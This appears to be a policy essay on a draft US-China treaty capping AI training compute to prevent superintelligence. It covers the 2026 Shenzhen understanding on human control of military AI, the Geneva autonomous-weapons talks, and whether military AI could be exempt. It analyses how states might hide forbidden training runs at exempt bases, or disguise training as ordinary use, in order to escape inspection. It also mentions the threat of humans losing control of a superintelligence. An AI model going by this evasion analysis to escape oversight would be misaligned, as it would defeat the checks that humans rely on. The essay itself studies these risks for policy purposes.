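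The limits also cover training much better than use. A cap on training doesn't stop people from getting better answers out of some newer models by letting them compute for longer. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but models have improved considerably since then, so an agreement would need a fresh assessment. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor how people used it, which would be more intrusive. Even then, somebody could run one copy of a stolen trillion-parameter model on the 16 chips the draft allows.

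Governments could lower the limits as the technology changed, but only if the United States and China agreed. The head of the technical body could lower them in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved it, and either could veto it before then. A country whose developers benefited from an outdated limit would have a motive to block any change.

Political will is the most obvious thing missing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. Both would have to let in each other's inspectors and accept heavy costs to their industries. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable all its larger groups of AI chips. It's hard to imagine either government agreeing to that now. The draft also couldn't guarantee that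 a departing country would comply. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

A severe scare could change governments' minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons, and a text and tested methods would then be useful to have ready. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with smaller steps, such as setting up a hotline, sharing information about data centers and testing inspection methods. They urge governments to begin tracking chips and investigating smuggling routes before there is any agreement. This seems sensible even for a government that doubts there will ever be a treaty, because it would help enforce export controls.

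Another argument is that the United States may not need an agreement yet. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead, Washington could control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. The smuggling cases suggest that the controls are not that strong, and distillation gets around the protection of weights. But China is still so far behind in computing capacity that the possibility can't be dismissed.

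## Human control of weapons and limits on superintelligence: two kinds of agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this. Preventing superintelligence requires limits on which models anyone builds, so even a firm promise about who decides to attack would do little to prevent it. It is less clear whether such limits could exempt the armed forces, which rely on AI and buy much of it from the leading developers.

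### What Trump and Xi agreed

Bessent worded the understanding in more than one way in a television interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover every drone strike. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second wording would allow a general to order an offensive and leave each strike to machines.

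Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who has to approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each and may end up approving whatever the software proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can act faster than its opponents. Waiting for a person to approve each step would slow it down.

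China's account is different. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff (2026). Neither that quotation nor the longer passages of the Chinese readout in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* mention weapons.

Taken literally, Xi's wording covers more than Bessent's, because it would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control even if it was never connected to a weapon. But Xi said only what the two countries should do and named no step that either would take.

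The leaders could have put an agreement on AI in writing. They did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Perhaps Beijing didn't accept Bessent's wording, or perhaps nobody had prepared a text. Without a written agreement, China could later deny having promised anything about weapons.

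Bessent also said that the understanding does not affect the competition over AI. He said that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". The understanding may have been easy to reach because keeping a person in the chain of command doesn't stop either country from training a larger model.

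### Earlier promises and the Geneva talks

Xi had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes that little further cooperation followed.

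The nuclear promise is fairly believable even though it came without inspections. It concerns a single decision that very few people can make and that neither leader would want to hand to a machine. A similar promise about conventional weapons would be harder to believe, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

In 2023 the United States also tried to get wider support for some common standards by issuing a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The declaration isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

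Countries hold talks in Geneva on binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

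The parties' review conference ended in the early hours of November 21, 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting. Løvold (2026), whose employer, Lex International, favors a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened. At the start of the week, a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Under the draft at two o'clock on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years and left its legal status open.

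Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both views have some merit. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but the countries that removed the word "negotiate" can also stop it from becoming binding.

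In Geneva in 2018, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban might have covered very few. A country that took this position could sign a pledge on human control and still develop fully autonomous weapons.

### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

The governments are also talking about AI in general. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to these talks when Trump visited China in May. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that officials had set the next one for November 27.

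The White House calls this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

Such a channel could help with either danger. A government could use it to explain that a drone had malfunctioned, or to warn that a developer had lost control of a model. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if the government with the problem was willing to admit it.

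Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the agenda item closest to a limit on superintelligence, because it concerns new models rather than weapons. But nothing he described would require a developer to hold back a model that failed a test.

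The dialogue isn't mainly about superintelligence, despite its name, though American terminology makes this easy to miss. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by asking Congress to ban "artificial superintelligence". Trump had said a few days earlier, according to VOA, that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he used the word to mean AI of every kind.

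### Limiting use and limiting what people build

A pledge on human control of weapons and a limit on superintelligence restrict different things, so countries could check each other's compliance in different ways.

| | Human control of weapons | Limit on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How people use a finished system | Which models people train, and some research |
| Scale | Many thousands of small devices and command posts | A fairly small number of large computing sites |
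| Signs of a breach | Attacks too fast for a person to approve, or captured software | Power use, waste heat, missing chips, or staff who talk |
| Harm if one side cheats | An advantage in battle, wrongful deaths, perhaps a wider war | Possibly a disaster for every country, including the cheat's own |

A few lines of code can determine whether a weapon waits for human approval. Suppose a drone finds a tank, sends a picture to its operator and attacks only if the operator approves. Its maker could add a setting that makes it attack anyway if no answer arrives within ten seconds, without changing the camera, chip or model weights. The army could also replace the software the day after an inspector read it.

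Wartime would provide some evidence. If an army jams the radio link and the enemy's drones keep hitting moving targets, the drones may be choosing the targets themselves. But some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, so a person can steer them without radio. Engineers could also examine the software in a captured drone, but only after someone had already used drones like it.

A large training run is harder to hide, because it uses a lot of power for months and its owner can't conceal that by changing a setting. This advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. The draft's restrictions on research are also hard to verify, like a pledge on human control, because a conversation between researchers about an idea looks much like any other conversation.

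The checks also need to be better when cheating would do more harm. A pledge to keep a person in charge of strikes would still prevent many mistakes if armies honored it nine times out of ten, but a superintelligence agreement might achieve nothing if even one secret project escaped it and succeeded. Scher and colleagues accept that AI weapons could help start wars and cause catastrophes on a scale nobody has seen, but they think humanity would probably survive those. They don't think it would survive losing control of a superintelligence.

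Nuclear weapons are an exception to the comparison, because one machine error involving them could kill millions of people. Someone who believes a country could control a superintelligence would describe the second danger as the risk of a cheating country dominating the others, but would also want strict inspections.

### Three military systems under the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require permission for training above 10^22 FLOP, and require monitoring for more than 16 H100 chips. These limits would affect some military systems far more than others.

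A drone's target-recognition model would normally be small enough to need no permission. A military version of the image classifier ResNet-50 could be trained with more than 3,000 times as much computation as the original and still stay under 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would finish a training run of that size in 18 days. An army might not be able to claim the draft's exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but most models of this sort would not need them.

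A planning assistant is more complicated. Suppose a defense contractor adapts a commercial model with 100 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of military documents, which is several thousand books' worth. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^9 tokens = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 6% of the amount that would require permission. The original developer may have used far more than 10^24 FLOP to train the commercial model, but the draft lets people keep running models that already exist. The contractor could therefore deliver the assistant.

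The army's assistant would still improve only slowly, because its developer couldn't train a much larger successor. Serving thousands of officers would also take many more than 16 chips, which would have to be at a site where foreign inspectors could watch them. A general staff would not want Chinese or American inspectors near the computers that held its war plans.

The third example is a defense laboratory that uses AI to automate AI research. Its staff might have existing models write training code, run experiments and propose better algorithms. With 10,000 H100s, the laboratory could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes, or more than 30 runs a day. If each run stayed just below the threshold, none would be large enough to need approval.

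Other rules in the draft would stop this laboratory. The laboratory has far more than 16 chips, so they would have to be monitored, and its research would be illegal. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone has a system that can automate AI research, because they fear such a system could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. Yet the laboratory makes no weapons and attacks nobody, so it could comply with the pledge Bessent described.

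### The case for leaving military AI out

Governments are unlikely to agree to give up weapons they rely on. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Even critics in Congress are mostly trying to regulate this expansion. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly would preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but neither has passed. Russia and the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so neither seems likely to accept a treaty that restricts both those weapons and superintelligence.

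Most military systems also pose little of the danger that a superintelligence agreement is meant to prevent. The Chinese military's known purchase notices are mainly for a few servers at a time, and a model that recognizes ships won't suddenly learn to design better AI. Leaving such systems out of the agreement would let inspectors concentrate on the sites that matter and enter fewer weapons laboratories.

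There are also precedents for a military exemption. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI leaves out national defense. Both would probably have been much harder to adopt without these exemptions. But the Act and the treaty mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI in civilian life, and a military exemption doesn't undo that protection. A limit on superintelligence has to work everywhere, so these precedents don't show that it would still work with a military exemption.

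### How an exemption could become a loophole

Armed forces increasingly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the companies most likely to attempt the training runs that the draft would ban. If a treaty exempted military work, each of them could cite its defense contract to claim the exemption. Chinese policy encourages private companies to serve the military, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could probably do the same.

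A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it is to separate military from civilian versions of a model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while defense officials wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of Trump's order and said the agreement included similar limits.

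The dispute was about how the customer could use models that had already been trained, not how large the next one should be. It also suggests that limits on use are difficult to maintain even within one country, where the supplier has a contract and can go to court. China would have no contract and no court to go to if it suspected that the Pentagon was breaking the Shenzhen understanding.

Secrecy makes the exemption riskier. Governments already keep inspectors and journalists away from military bases, so an exempt base would be the obvious place for a forbidden project. An intelligence agency that saw a new power line to the base would know that something there used a lot of electricity, but it couldn't ask for an inspection if the treaty exempted the site.

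The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar gap. It bars most countries from making nuclear weapons but not from building nuclear-powered submarines, and the standard inspection agreement lets a country withdraw uranium from normal inspection while using it for a submarine reactor. Some of these reactors run on uranium that could also be used in bombs. No country has yet used the provision to hide a bomb program, but nonproliferation experts have worried about it for decades. The gap would be wider for AI, because a country can switch chips from an exempt task to a forbidden one by loading different software.

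An exemption for defense laboratories would probably also attract the most dangerous work to them. If only civilian developers had to stop at 10^24 FLOP, there would be a reason to move the best researchers and the newest chips to defense laboratories. Each government would then expect the other to be building superintelligence in secret, and the treaty's exemption would make such a project easier to justify.

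### Exempting uses but not training runs

A compromise would let armed forces use AI as they liked but hold them to the same limits on training and chips as civilians. A treaty on superintelligence would then not cover drones. Human control of weapons would be left to talks in Geneva or to a written version of the Shenzhen understanding, and a failure there would not end the limits on training.

This would handle two of the three examples well. The army could train its target-recognition model on 16 chips and use it in any weapon. It could also keep its planning assistant if the assistant used an existing model. The limits would still apply to a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a military data center.

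Inspectors would have to check that military chips were running models and not training them, without seeing war plans. Countries could slow the links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centers that only run existing models. A group of 16 H100s could run a large model but would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could look at the cables and measure the traffic without reading any of it. American and Russian inspectors accepted similar restrictions under the New START treaty, counting warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

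The line between use and training isn't always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and its developers then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts often takes most of the computing, and it could look like ordinary use to an inspector outside the room. The military could also save its models' answers and send them to a hidden site as training data. Inspectors would have to count the attempts as part of the training run and know what the answers were for.

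Secret training data is another difficulty. A navy that wanted to train a sonar model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission under the draft, and would have to show its code and recordings to both countries' inspectors. It would almost certainly refuse. Most such models could stay below 10^22 FLOP, but a treaty might also have to let each military have one small, unmonitored cluster. The size of that cluster matters a great deal:

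| Unmonitored H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | About 400 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |

An allowance of 100 chips would let a military break the draft's limit about once a year, but would leave it very far from the larger run. With 10,000 chips, it could make substantial progress toward that run, and algorithmic progress would shorten the remaining time. The parties could probably accept 100. They would also have to prevent a country from claiming a separate allowance for each of its bases.

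The compromise would also preserve some advantages. If American models were better when the limits took effect, the American military would have better planning assistants for as long as the agreement lasted. China might demand access to those models, or time to catch up before the limits took effect. American officials could reply that China can copy or distill many of the models anyway, but they would be reluctant to promote the agreement on that basis.

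The defense laboratory remains the hardest case. If its staff invented better training methods by only running existing models, they would technically be using AI, not training it. The exemption would therefore have to exclude all AI research, regardless of who did it or why. Inspectors who measured power and data traffic could not tell whether a model was writing a battle plan or a new training algorithm, so the other side would have to rely on spies and the laboratory's own staff to find out.
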